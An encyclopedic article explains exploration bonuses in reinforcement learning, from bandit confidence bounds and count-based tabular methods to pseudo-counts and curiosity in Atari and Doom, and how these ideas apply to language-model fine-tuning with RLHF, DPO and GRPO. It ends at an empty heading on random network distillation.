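# Exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning and in language model fine-tuning

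## Exploration, reward and the fine-tuning of language models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. An exploration bonus is extra reward, or an extra term in the training objective, that favours actions or outputs the agent knows little about. Researchers developed these bonuses for small decision problems and later for video games, where an agent with no prior knowledge may otherwise never find the reward. Since 2024 several groups have tried to apply them to language models, whose training now routinely includes reinforcement learning. Whether the bonuses work for language models is disputed among both theorists and experimenters.

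Driving to work each morning is a simple example of a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the situation in which the driver, or agent, has to act, including the hour, the weather and the day of the week. Her action is the route she chooses. The reward is a number that scores the outcome, here the negative of the journey time. Her policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance taking the motorway nine days in ten and going through the town centre otherwise. In most problems of interest, the action also affects the next state, so the agent has to maximise the sum of rewards over a whole episode.

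Suppose she has driven the motorway 200 times, averaging 30 minutes, and the town centre 100 times, averaging 45. She has tried a country lane once, behind a tractor, and it took 38 minutes. If she always picks the route with the best record (exploitation), she will never drive the lane again. If the lane really averages 22 minutes, she will lose 8 minutes a day for as long as she keeps the job. Her regret is the total time she has lost compared with taking the best route from the start, and it grows by 2,000 minutes over 250 working days. To avoid this, she has to try a route that looks worse on some mornings (exploration).

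She faces two kinds of uncertainty. Traffic on the motorway varies from day to day, and a 201st trip will not change that, so this randomness is irreducible. Her ignorance of the lane's average is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. Exploration helps only when the uncertainty is epistemic. If she rewarded herself for surprise itself, she would keep going back to whichever road had the most erratic traffic.

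### Three ways to explore

The crudest method is to add noise to the actions. On one morning in ten, she picks a route at random. She will eventually try the lane this way, but the random picks will send her through the town centre just as often, even though she already knows all she needs to about that route.

A second method changes the objective to keep the policy random. It adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the reward, which stops the policy from settling on one action too early. Entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. With two routes, it is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.20 when the split is 95 to 5. Papers often call the added term an entropy bonus, but it depends only on the policy's probabilities. A driver who has taken every road a thousand times would get the same bonus as a newcomer who chooses roads with the same probabilities,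 so it is not an exploration bonus in the sense used here.

An exploration bonus in the strict sense depends on what the learner has seen. Suppose the driver subtracts 10/√n minutes from each route's average time, where n is the number of times she has driven it. The lane then counts as 38 − 10 = 28 minutes, the motorway as 30 − 0.7 = 29.3 and the town centre as 45 − 1 = 44, so she takes the lane. If this second trip takes 22 minutes, the lane's average drops to 30, its bonus shrinks to 7.1, and she takes it again. If the second trip takes 40, the lane counts as 31.9 and she goes back to the motorway. This is a form of optimism, which means acting as if uncertain options were as good as the evidence allows. The bonus is also an example of intrinsic reward, because the agent computes it from its own records rather than receiving it from the task.

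All three have counterparts in language models, which the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats separately as temperature sampling, entropy regularisation and intrinsic motivation. Temperature sampling is the language-model version of action noise. The model gives every candidate for the next word a score, and sampling picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. If two candidates differ in score by 3, the weaker one comes up 4.7% of the time at τ = 1 and 18% of the time at τ = 2. Raising the temperature makes a weak candidate more likely whether it would open up a new line of reasoning or is simply a mistake.

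### The language model as a policy

Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) by pretraining on a very large body of text, then learns to follow instructions from examples in supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is called the reference model, written π_ref, and reinforcement learning starts from a copy of it.

One can describe the further training in two ways. In the token-by-token view, as Yang and colleagues lay it out, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state follows with certainty, since it is the old text with one token appended, so all the randomness sits in the policy. The reward is usually zero until the response ends. In the whole-response view the prompt is the state, the complete response is a single action, and the episode is over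 after one step. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, treats this as the usual setting for training on human preferences. The two fit together, because the probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

The choice of view matters for exploration. If a whole response counts as one action, a model such as Llama 3, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, has roughly 10⁵¹⁰ possible actions for a response of a hundred tokens. The driver's counter n would stay at zero for practically all of them. But the model's starting point is far better than the driver's. An agent in classic reinforcement learning usually begins with a random policy, as Lambert points out, whereas the reference model already puts nearly all its probability on fluent and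 mostly sensible text. The same probabilities also mean that there are some responses it hardly ever produces.

### From comparisons to a reward

For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. The standard dataset therefore consists of prompts, each with two responses sampled from the reference model and a label for the preferred one. To turn the labels into a reward, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score r and

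P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% if A's score is 1 point higher and 88% if it is 2 points higher. A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a new output layer, trained to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is 0.31 when the model scores the winner 1 point above the loser and 1.31 when it scores the winner 1 point below.

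The formula uses only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding any amount f(x) to the score of every response to prompt x changes no predicted preference. The data therefore determine the scores only up to such a shift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the shift also leaves the best policy unchanged under the training objective described below.

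Preference labels involve both kinds of uncertainty. If two responses are equally good, raters will split evenly, and the next label stays unpredictable however many are collected. More labels do improve the estimate of the win rate, whose standard error falls from 25 percentage points after 4 labels to 2.5 after 400. An exploration bonus for preference data should depend on this standard error and ignore the randomness of individual labels.

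### The penalised objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, the obvious step is to train the policy for the highest score. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates (overoptimisation). The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the policy π produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty serves to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and to prevent it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref.

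The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Put this into the objective and what remains is β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is best when π equals π*.

A prompt might have three possible responses. Response A is the model's usual answer and is mediocre, B is less common and better, and C is excellent, but the reference model produces it once in a thousand samples.

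| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 76.5% | 2.4% |
| B | 1 | 9.9% | 22.9% | 39.1% |
| C | 2 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 58.6% |

At β = 1, C remains rare even though it has the highest reward. This is the correct optimum, because the penalty for moving probability onto C outweighs the two extra points of reward. At β = 0.2, C becomes the most common answer. For C to overtake A, the reward gap of 2 has to exceed β times log(0.9/0.001), which means β must be below about 0.29. Finding rare responses therefore matters mainly when β is small, since with a large β they would be of little use even once found.

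The formula gives where training should end, but it assumes we know r for every response. With 10⁵¹⁰ responses, we can't even compute Z, so training has to work from samples.

### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can run the formula backwards. If π* follows from r, then r follows from π*, up to the term β log Z(x), which is the same for all responses to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so that term cancels. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, trains the language model on the comparisons directly, with the loss

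−log σ( β log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)] ).

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) serves as the reward. In the table at β = 0.2, it is 0.2 × log(0.586/0.001), or about 1.27, for C and about −0.73 for A. The difference is 2, which is the true gap. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers the probability of the loser, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair wrongly. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as reinforcement learning with a separate reward model on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, and much simpler to run.

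DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as the two-stage method, but it can do so only if the comparisons determine the reward. If no pair in the dataset contains response C, the loss has no term for C, and any change in its probability is a by-product of training on responses A and B.

The source of the pairs therefore matters. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, typically made of samples from the reference model, while online training keeps adding new comparisons. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) describe the basic online loop: sample two responses from the current policy, have a person or another language model label them, add the pair to the dataset, refit the policy and repeat. Because the data change with the policy, raters see many more examples of B once it becomes common. But new responses still come only from the randomness of the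 policy's sampling. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration and argue that it is unlikely to produce a novel and correct proof.

### Rewards that a program can check

Mathematics and programming tasks often don't need raters, because a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, or run the code against a test suite, and return a reward of 1 or 0. The most widely used algorithm with such verifiable rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same problem and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives this formula for rewards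 of 0 and 1. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If 2 answers in a group of 8 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rarer. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. According to Lambert, many teams therefore test each problem beforehand and keep those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This is a sensible use of computing time, but it also removes the problems on which better exploration would help most. Lambert adds that many recent runs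 drop the KL penalty, since a checked answer is harder to game than a learned score and the policy then has more room to explore.

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, is a common measure of what a policy can reach. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, pass@8 is 15% and pass@64 is 73%. A GRPO group of eight answers to that problem therefore has a 15% chance of containing a correct one to reinforce.

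Averaged over many problems, pass@1 and pass@8 can rank two models in opposite orders. A model that solves half the problems every time and the rest never has a pass@k of 50% at every k. A model that solves each problem on one try in five has a pass@1 of only 20% but a pass@8 of 83%. A user with one question would prefer the first model, but further training can improve the second on far more problems, because it solves each of them some of the time.

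### Reinforcing what never comes up

An offline dataset contains C only if the reference model produced it when someone collected the pairs. Online training labels the current policy's answers, and GRPO compares a few of them with one another. If the policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing C, a hundred samples have a 9.5% chance of including it. Yang and colleagues point out that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step of a 40-step proof right four times in five will get the whole proof right about once in 7,500 attempts.

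Reinforcing B may raise the probability of C a little if the network treats the two as similar, but this isn't guaranteed. A higher temperature would make the policy sample C more often, but it would do the same for every other rare response, and most of those are rare because they are bad. None of these methods can reinforce a response directly until the policy samples it, so the remaining problem is how to make the policy sample the good responses that it now rarely gives.

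## Why bonuses work in bandits and small decision problems

For problems with only a few states and actions, researchers have proved that the right bonus leads an agent to good options it would otherwise rarely try, while giving up little reward during the search. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player faces K slot machines, or arms. Each arm pays a random reward between 0 and 1, with an average the player doesn't know. She pulls one arm at a time, and nothing she does changes the payouts. The driver choosing among three routes faces a bandit with three arms.

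The driver's bonus of 10/√n minutes was arbitrary. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) derives a bonus from the statistics of averages and proves a limit on how much a player who uses it can lose.

### The UCB1 rule

Their rule, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), is to pull every arm once and from then on to pull the arm with the largest index

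mean + √(2 ln t / n),

where the mean is the arm's average reward so far, n is the number of times the player has pulled it, and t is the total number of pulls. Suppose that after 100 pulls arm A has a mean of 0.6 from 90 pulls and arm B has a mean of 0.5 from 10. A's index is 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and B's is 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46, so the player pulls B. If B's average stays at 0.5, she will pull it 44 times in a row before A's index is again the higher of the two.

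The bonus is the margin of error of the average. For rewards between 0 and 1, the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound implies that an average of n pulls falls short of the true mean by a or more with probability at most exp(−2na²), and the same limit holds for overshooting. Setting a = √(2 ln t / n) makes this limit 1/t⁴, which is one in a hundred million at t = 100. An arm's index is therefore almost always above its true mean. Each pull of an arm shrinks its bonus, while the factor ln t slowly raises the bonus of a neglected arm, so the player never abandons an arm for good. The constant 2 is chosen for convenience in the proof, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses 3/2.

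### Why optimism keeps regret small

A player who always pulls the arm with the best average may never find out that she has underestimated another arm, because she stops pulling it. Optimism replaces underestimates with overestimates, which correct themselves because she keeps pulling the overestimated arm and its average comes down.

The argument becomes exact if we suppose that every average lies within its bonus of the true mean. Write μ* for the true mean of the best arm and μᵢ for that of the arm i that the player pulls. She pulls i only if its index is at least that of the best arm. The index of i is at most μᵢ plus two bonuses, one for a possible overestimate in the average and one that the rule adds. Hence

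μ* ≤ index of the best arm ≤ index of arm i ≤ μᵢ + 2√(2 ln t / n).

The loss from a single pull, μ* − μᵢ, is therefore at most twice the bonus of the arm pulled. An arm pulled with a small bonus is nearly as good as the best one, and pulling an arm with a large bonus shrinks that bonus. Total regret is at most twice the sum of these shrinking bonuses, plus a small amount for the rare cases when an average falls outside its margin.

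Auer and colleagues turn this into a limit on the number of wasted pulls. Let Δ be the gap between an arm's mean and the best arm's. Once the player has pulled the arm 8 ln T/Δ² times, twice its bonus is no more than Δ, and she will not choose it again within T pulls unless an average is misleading. Misleading averages add fewer than five pulls per arm in expectation. Each wasted pull costs Δ, so

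regret after T pulls ≤ Σ 8 ln T/Δᵢ + 4.3 Σ Δᵢ,

with both sums over the inferior arms. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 1,100 after a million pulls, whereas tossing a coin each time would lose 50,000. A player who picks at random on one pull in ten and otherwise always chooses correctly would lose 5,000, and her losses keep growing in proportion to T. The bound is loose for short runs, though. After 10,000 pulls it is about 740, and the coin would have lost only 500.

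Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no method that does well on all bandits of a given kind can do better than logarithmic growth. In the long run, such a method must pull an inferior arm at least about (ln T)/D times, where D is the KL divergence between that arm's rewards and the best arm's. For arms that pay 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.6, this minimum is about 49 ln T pulls, while the upper bound for UCB1 is about 800 ln T. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes how a smaller bonus and a sharper proof remove most of this difference.

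The logarithmic bound is useless when two arms are almost equal. With a gap of 0.001, it allows a loss of 110,000 over a million pulls, although a player who chose wrongly every time would lose only 1,000. Adding up the bonuses directly gives a bound that doesn't depend on the gaps. The sum of 1/√n over the first N pulls of an arm is less than 2√N, so total regret is at most about 4√(2KT ln T). *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2019) uses a proof of this kind to show that regret grows no faster than √(T ln T) for a fixed set of arms. Total regret still rises, but the average loss per pull falls towards zero. With two arms and a million pulls, the average is at most 0.03.

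In simulations, random exploration did better than these bounds might suggest. Auer and colleagues ran seven bandits with two or ten arms for 100,000 pulls each and averaged the results over 100 runs. Exploring at random with a probability that fell in proportion to 1/t almost always did best when the rate was tuned for each bandit, but performance dropped quickly when the tuning was poor. This method also used the gap between the two best arms, which a real player wouldn't know. A variant of UCB1 with a smaller bonus for low-variance arms usually did about as well without that information, though Auer and colleagues could not prove a bound for it. Well-tuned random exploration can therefore be good enough in a bandit, but the case for a bonus is much stronger when the reward lies many steps away.

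### Noise on a chain of states

In most problems an action also affects the next state. The agent then needs an estimate of Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The value of a state is the highest Q among its actions.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem in which an agent must cross a chain of N states. Each state has two buttons. One moves the agent along the chain and gives a reward of −0.01/N, and the other takes it off the chain for the rest of the episode and gives a reward of 0. The agent has to learn which button is which separately in each state. At the end of the chain is a chest, which is equally likely to hold treasure (a reward of 1) or a bomb (a reward of −1).

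An agent that presses buttons at random reaches the chest with probability (1/2)^N. On average it needs 1,024 episodes when N is 10, about a million when N is 20 and about 10¹⁵ when N is 50. Adding noise to a policy that otherwise maximises expected reward is no better, because the agent learns that moving along the chain reduces its reward and then avoids it. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) reaches the same conclusion on a similar chain, both for an agent that sometimes acts at random and for one that uses temperature sampling.

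A bonus that accounts for only the next step also fails. Once the agent has learned what both buttons do in the first state, pressing them again gives it no new information. Moving on still carries a penalty of 0.01/N, so the agent leaves the chain and probably never reaches the chest.

An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it has looked inside. It can reach the chest only by following the chain, so in each episode it presses the correct buttons it already knows and guesses at the first unfamiliar state. It learns at least one more button per episode, so it opens the chest within N episodes. For N = 50, that is at most 50 episodes instead of 10¹⁵. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, because the agent accepts several small losses in a row for information that comes only at the end.

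### Count bonuses and the value function

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, put this kind of optimism into a bonus that works for any problem small enough to fit in a table. Their algorithm, MBIE-EB, counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s, written n(s, a). It also records the average reward r̂(s, a) and the observed frequency p̂(s′|s, a) of each next state s′. It then solves

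Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + c/√n(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′|s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The constant c sets the size of the bonus, and the discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q. Because Q is on both sides of the equation, a bonus for one rarely tried action raises the Q of every action that leads towards it.

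In a corridor with c = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent at the entrance can either leave, which gives a reward of 0.4 and ends the episode, or walk five steps to a door. It has left 400 times and taken each step 400 times, so each of these actions has a bonus of 1/√400 = 0.05. It has opened the door once and found nothing, so opening it again has a bonus of 1. One step before the door, Q for walking on is 0.05 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. Two steps before it, Q is 0.905, and at the entrance it is 0.80. Q for leaving is only 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, so the agent walks to the door.

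After the agent finds nothing for the sixth time, the door's bonus has fallen to 0.41 and the Q of walking towards it to 0.44, so the agent leaves. An agent that used only the bonus of its next action would have left at the start, because both actions at the entrance have the same bonus and leaving gives more reward.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses a cruder form of optimism. The agent assumes that an action leads to the highest possible reward until it has tried that action a fixed number of times, and then relies on what it has observed.

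The proof for MBIE-EB resembles the one for bandits. When the agent's plan has a fair chance of reaching an action it has not yet tried often enough, the agent is likely to learn something, which can happen only a limited number of times because the table is finite. Otherwise, the agent will mostly take familiar actions, for which its estimates are accurate. The bonus makes its estimate of the plan's value at least as high as the value of the best possible plan, and that estimate is nearly correct for familiar actions, so the plan must be close to the best.

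Strehl and Littman conclude that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal on all but about

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. This is a polynomial, so it avoids the exponential growth that random noise suffers on the chain. Even so, the guarantee is weak for small problems. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it comes to 2 × 10¹¹ steps. The best lower bound they cite comes to 2,000 for the same numbers, and they say that a different type of statistical bound might improve their result.

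### Features instead of counts

Count bonuses need a table with a row for every state, and a larger table takes longer to fill. According to *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019), no method can keep worst-case regret below the order of √(H²SAT) unless the problem has further structure, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. This bound makes learning impractical in a problem with 10¹² states and no such structure.

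The structure they assume is that a list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(s, a), describes each state and action, and that both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next states are linear in φ. What the agent learns about one action then applies to every action with similar features. To keep track of its experience, it adds up the matrices φφᵀ of all the actions it has taken:

Σ = λI + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ + …

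Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes Σ invertible from the start. The bonus for an action with features φ is

c · √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ).

Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and all 99 actions the agent has taken had features (1, 0). Then Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, and the bonus for features (x, y) is c√(x²/100 + y²).

| Features of the action | Times tried | Bonus, with c = 1 |
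|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 99 | 0.10 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0 | 0.30 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.80 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 |

A count bonus would be the same for the last three actions, since the agent has tried none of them. The feature bonus is small for (0.96, 0.28), which resembles the familiar action, and large for (0, 1), which has nothing in common with it. If the agent tries (0, 1) three times, the second entry of Σ rises to 4, and the bonus for (0.6, 0.8) falls from 0.80 to 0.40 even though the agent still hasn't tried that action. The feature vectors with a given bonus form an ellipse, so researchers often call this the elliptical bonus.

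Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the direction φ. If we call this number m, the bonus is c/√m, the same form as before. When each state-action pair has its own feature, m is the pair's count plus λ. For bandits, which have only one step, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) derives the margins of error behind the bonus and obtains a regret of about d√T, up to logarithmic factors. Over many steps, the agent again has to carry the bonus back through Q. Jin and colleagues note that simply reusing a bandit method at every step gives a regret that grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

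With the bonus inside the value function, the proven regret bound is of order √(d³H³T), which doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. The result relies on the linear assumption. If the true transition probabilities differ from the linear description by ζ, the bound gains a term of order ζdHT. This term grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per step may never fall to zero.

### Thompson sampling

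In 1933, Thompson proposed a different method, which makes an agent explore without any bonus. The agent keeps a probability for every hypothesis about the problem and updates these probabilities as rewards come in. Before each choice, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its probability and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The agent therefore chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the agent explores automatically as long as it is uncertain.

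In the earlier example of arms A and B, suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the agent initially considers every success rate equally likely. After 54 successes in 90 pulls of A and 5 in 10 pulls of B, the agent draws a higher success rate for B than for A about a quarter of the time, and pulls B when it does. UCB1 would choose B every time. With 100 pulls of each arm and the same averages, the agent would pull B only about 8% of the time.

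In problems with many steps, the agent has to keep the same hypothesis for a whole episode. On the chain, half of the hypotheses it draws put treasure in the chest. In those episodes it behaves like the optimistic agent, so Osband and colleagues expect it to succeed within 2N episodes. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, it would often switch between them and fail to reach the chest.

Sampling is slightly slower than optimism here, but it can be much easier to compute. Optimism requires finding the best value consistent with the evidence, which is often intractable in large problems. Osband and colleagues approximate a random draw by adding noise to the recorded data and fitting a value function to the result. This method also works with neural networks. They prove a regret bound for the tabular version, but it holds on average over a prior distribution of problems, so it is weaker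 than a worst-case bound.

Neither Thompson sampling nor upper confidence bounds is optimal. Osband and colleagues mention problems with complicated information structures in which an agent can explore much more efficiently than either method does. For instance, pulling over to read a traffic bulletin is never the fastest way to work. A driver using either method picks only actions that might be the fastest, so she would never pull over, even if the bulletin would tell her which route to take for the rest of the year.

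### The conditions behind the proofs

All of these results assume that after each try the agent observes the true reward or a noisy one with the right average. More tries average out random noise but don't correct a consistent error. If arm B's display overstated its payouts by 0.3, its apparent mean would settle at 0.8 instead of 0.5. Further pulls would make the player more certain of 0.8, and UCB1 would end up choosing B almost every time. The argument for optimism depends on the agent finding out that an overrated option is bad by trying it, which may not happen with a learned reward model.

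The agent must also be able to recover from its mistakes. A bandit player who wastes a pull can choose another arm on the next one, and on the chain every episode starts over. Strehl and Littman give an example in which the first action leads permanently to either a high-reward region or a low-reward one, and no learner can know in advance which action to choose. They therefore compare the agent with the best policy from whatever state it has reached, so their guarantee excludes the reward lost by entering the wrong region. Brafman and Tennenholtz likewise consider their results mainly of interest when every state can always be reached from every other.

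The bonus has to shrink towards zero as the agent gains experience. If only arm B kept a fixed bonus of 0.2, the player would rate B at 0.7 and A at 0.6, and would lose 0.1 on every pull forever. The requirement is stricter in problems with many steps, because the bonuses add up. Strehl and Littman need the bonus for a well-tried action, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), to be below the error they will tolerate. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 100, so a leftover bonus of 0.01 per step can distort a plan's value by as much as 1.

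The bonus shrinks only if the agent returns to the same states or meets new ones with familiar features. If no state ever recurs, every count stays at zero and every action has the same bonus, so the bonus does not guide the agent. Features solve this only if they reflect what matters for the reward. In a video game, the exact image on the screen may never repeat, so designers of game-playing agents replaced counts with pseudo-counts, which estimate how familiar a new image is.

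## Curiosity and novelty bonuses tested in video games

An Atari 2600 screen has 210 × 160 pixels, and two visits to the same place in a game rarely look identical, because an enemy has moved or a counter has changed. From 2016 onwards, researchers therefore tried substitutes for exact visit counts. Some estimated a kind of count, while others measured how badly a neural network predicted something about the image. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same division.

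### A game that defeats random play

The standard test for curiosity and novelty bonuses was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a pyramid full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms. To leave the first room, the agent must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, 2016). An agent that presses buttons at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, 2018). Later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

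Burda and colleagues note that several strong learning algorithms average about 2,500 points without any special exploration method, because they make good use of rare chance successes. A bonus therefore has to beat that score, not just zero, to show that it helps.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues start from a density model, a program that gives every image a probability based on the images seen so far. For each new image, they note its probability ρ, train the model on the image once, and note the new probability ρ′. They then ask which count N̂, out of which total n̂, would explain both numbers:

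ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If training on the image raises its probability from 1% to 1.49%, the pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, the model has little left to learn about the image and the pseudo-count is 99. The bonus is 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. This gives 0.5 for a completely new image, 0.035 for a pseudo-count of 2 and 0.005 for 99. Apart from the added 0.01, this is the bonus of Strehl and Littman with N̂ in place of n.

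Their density model, called CTS, shrinks the screen to 42 × 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, predicts each pixel from four of its neighbours and multiplies the probabilities. An image the agent has never seen can therefore have a positive pseudo-count if its parts are familiar. Bellemare and colleagues checked the pseudo-counts in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew, on average, in proportion to the true count, though it was only a fraction of it. That fraction differed between the far side and the starting position, so rescaling the bonus by a constant would not correct for it.

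The theory also requires that seeing an image never lower the probability the model assigns to it, and that the model learn more slowly as it sees more data. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) repeats the second requirement for neural networks. If the model's learning did not slow, its probabilities would keep changing and its pseudo-counts would stop growing in proportion to the true counts.

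On Montezuma's Revenge, Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q from the screen. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for the agent without it. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. These scores also depended on training the DQN partly on the total reward of whole episodes. Without this change, its performance soon deteriorated, although it still explored more than the agent without a bonus. When Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to a different algorithm, A3C, the average score after 200 million frames was only 1,127.

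They also trained A3C on 60 games. The bonus reduced the number of games on which it failed to score 50% more than random play from 15 to 10. Scores on some individual games rose or fell sharply. In one set of runs, the bonus raised the average score on Zaxxon from 121 to 7,956 but lowered it on Up and Down from 34,363 to 8,706.

A bonus proportional to 1/N̂, without the square root, did worse over the 60 games. Bellemare and colleagues suspect that it shrinks too quickly. They cite Kolter and Ng, who proved in 2009 that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/n can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, even in a small tabular problem.

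### Prediction error in a learned feature space

Another approach rewards the agent for surprise, for example by training a network to predict the next image and using its error as the bonus. But nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move in a breeze, so an agent would keep earning the bonus for watching a tree. The intrinsic curiosity module in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) is designed to remove such details before measuring the error. It has three parts.

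1. An encoder turns each image s into a list of numbers, φ(s).
2. An inverse model looks at φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁) and guesses which action the agent took between them. The encoder learns from the same errors, so it has no reason to represent leaves, which carry no information about the action.
3. A forward model takes φ(sₜ) and the action and predicts φ(sₜ₊₁). Its prediction is φ̂(sₜ₊₁).

The bonus is the squared error of the forward model,

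c · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²,

where c sets its size. The encoder, the inverse model and the forward model all keep training while the agent plays, so the bonus falls for transitions that the agent has learned to predict.

Pathak and colleagues tested their curiosity module mainly in a nine-room maze in the three-dimensional game Doom, not in Montezuma's Revenge. The only reward in the maze is 1 for finding a vest within 2,100 steps. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, A3C alone never learned to find it, but A3C with the module eventually found it every time. From 350 steps away, the module succeeded in 66% of runs, and a version that predicted raw pixels never succeeded. Each method had only three runs, so 66% presumably means two of them. Replacing the bonus with random numbers did not work, so the gain did not come from noise in the reward.

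They also trained agents on Super Mario Bros with no reward except the bonus. These agents crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to avoid or kill enemies, probably because dying early confined them to scenes they could already predict. The agents never got past a pit 38% of the way through, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. On the third level, further training with the bonus reduced the average distance the agent covered from 319 to 98. It had learned to predict everything up to an obstacle it could not pass, so almost no bonus remained and its policy slowly degenerated. A vanishing bonus is desirable in the proofs for small problems because the agent there still has a task reward to maximise.

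### Random network distillation

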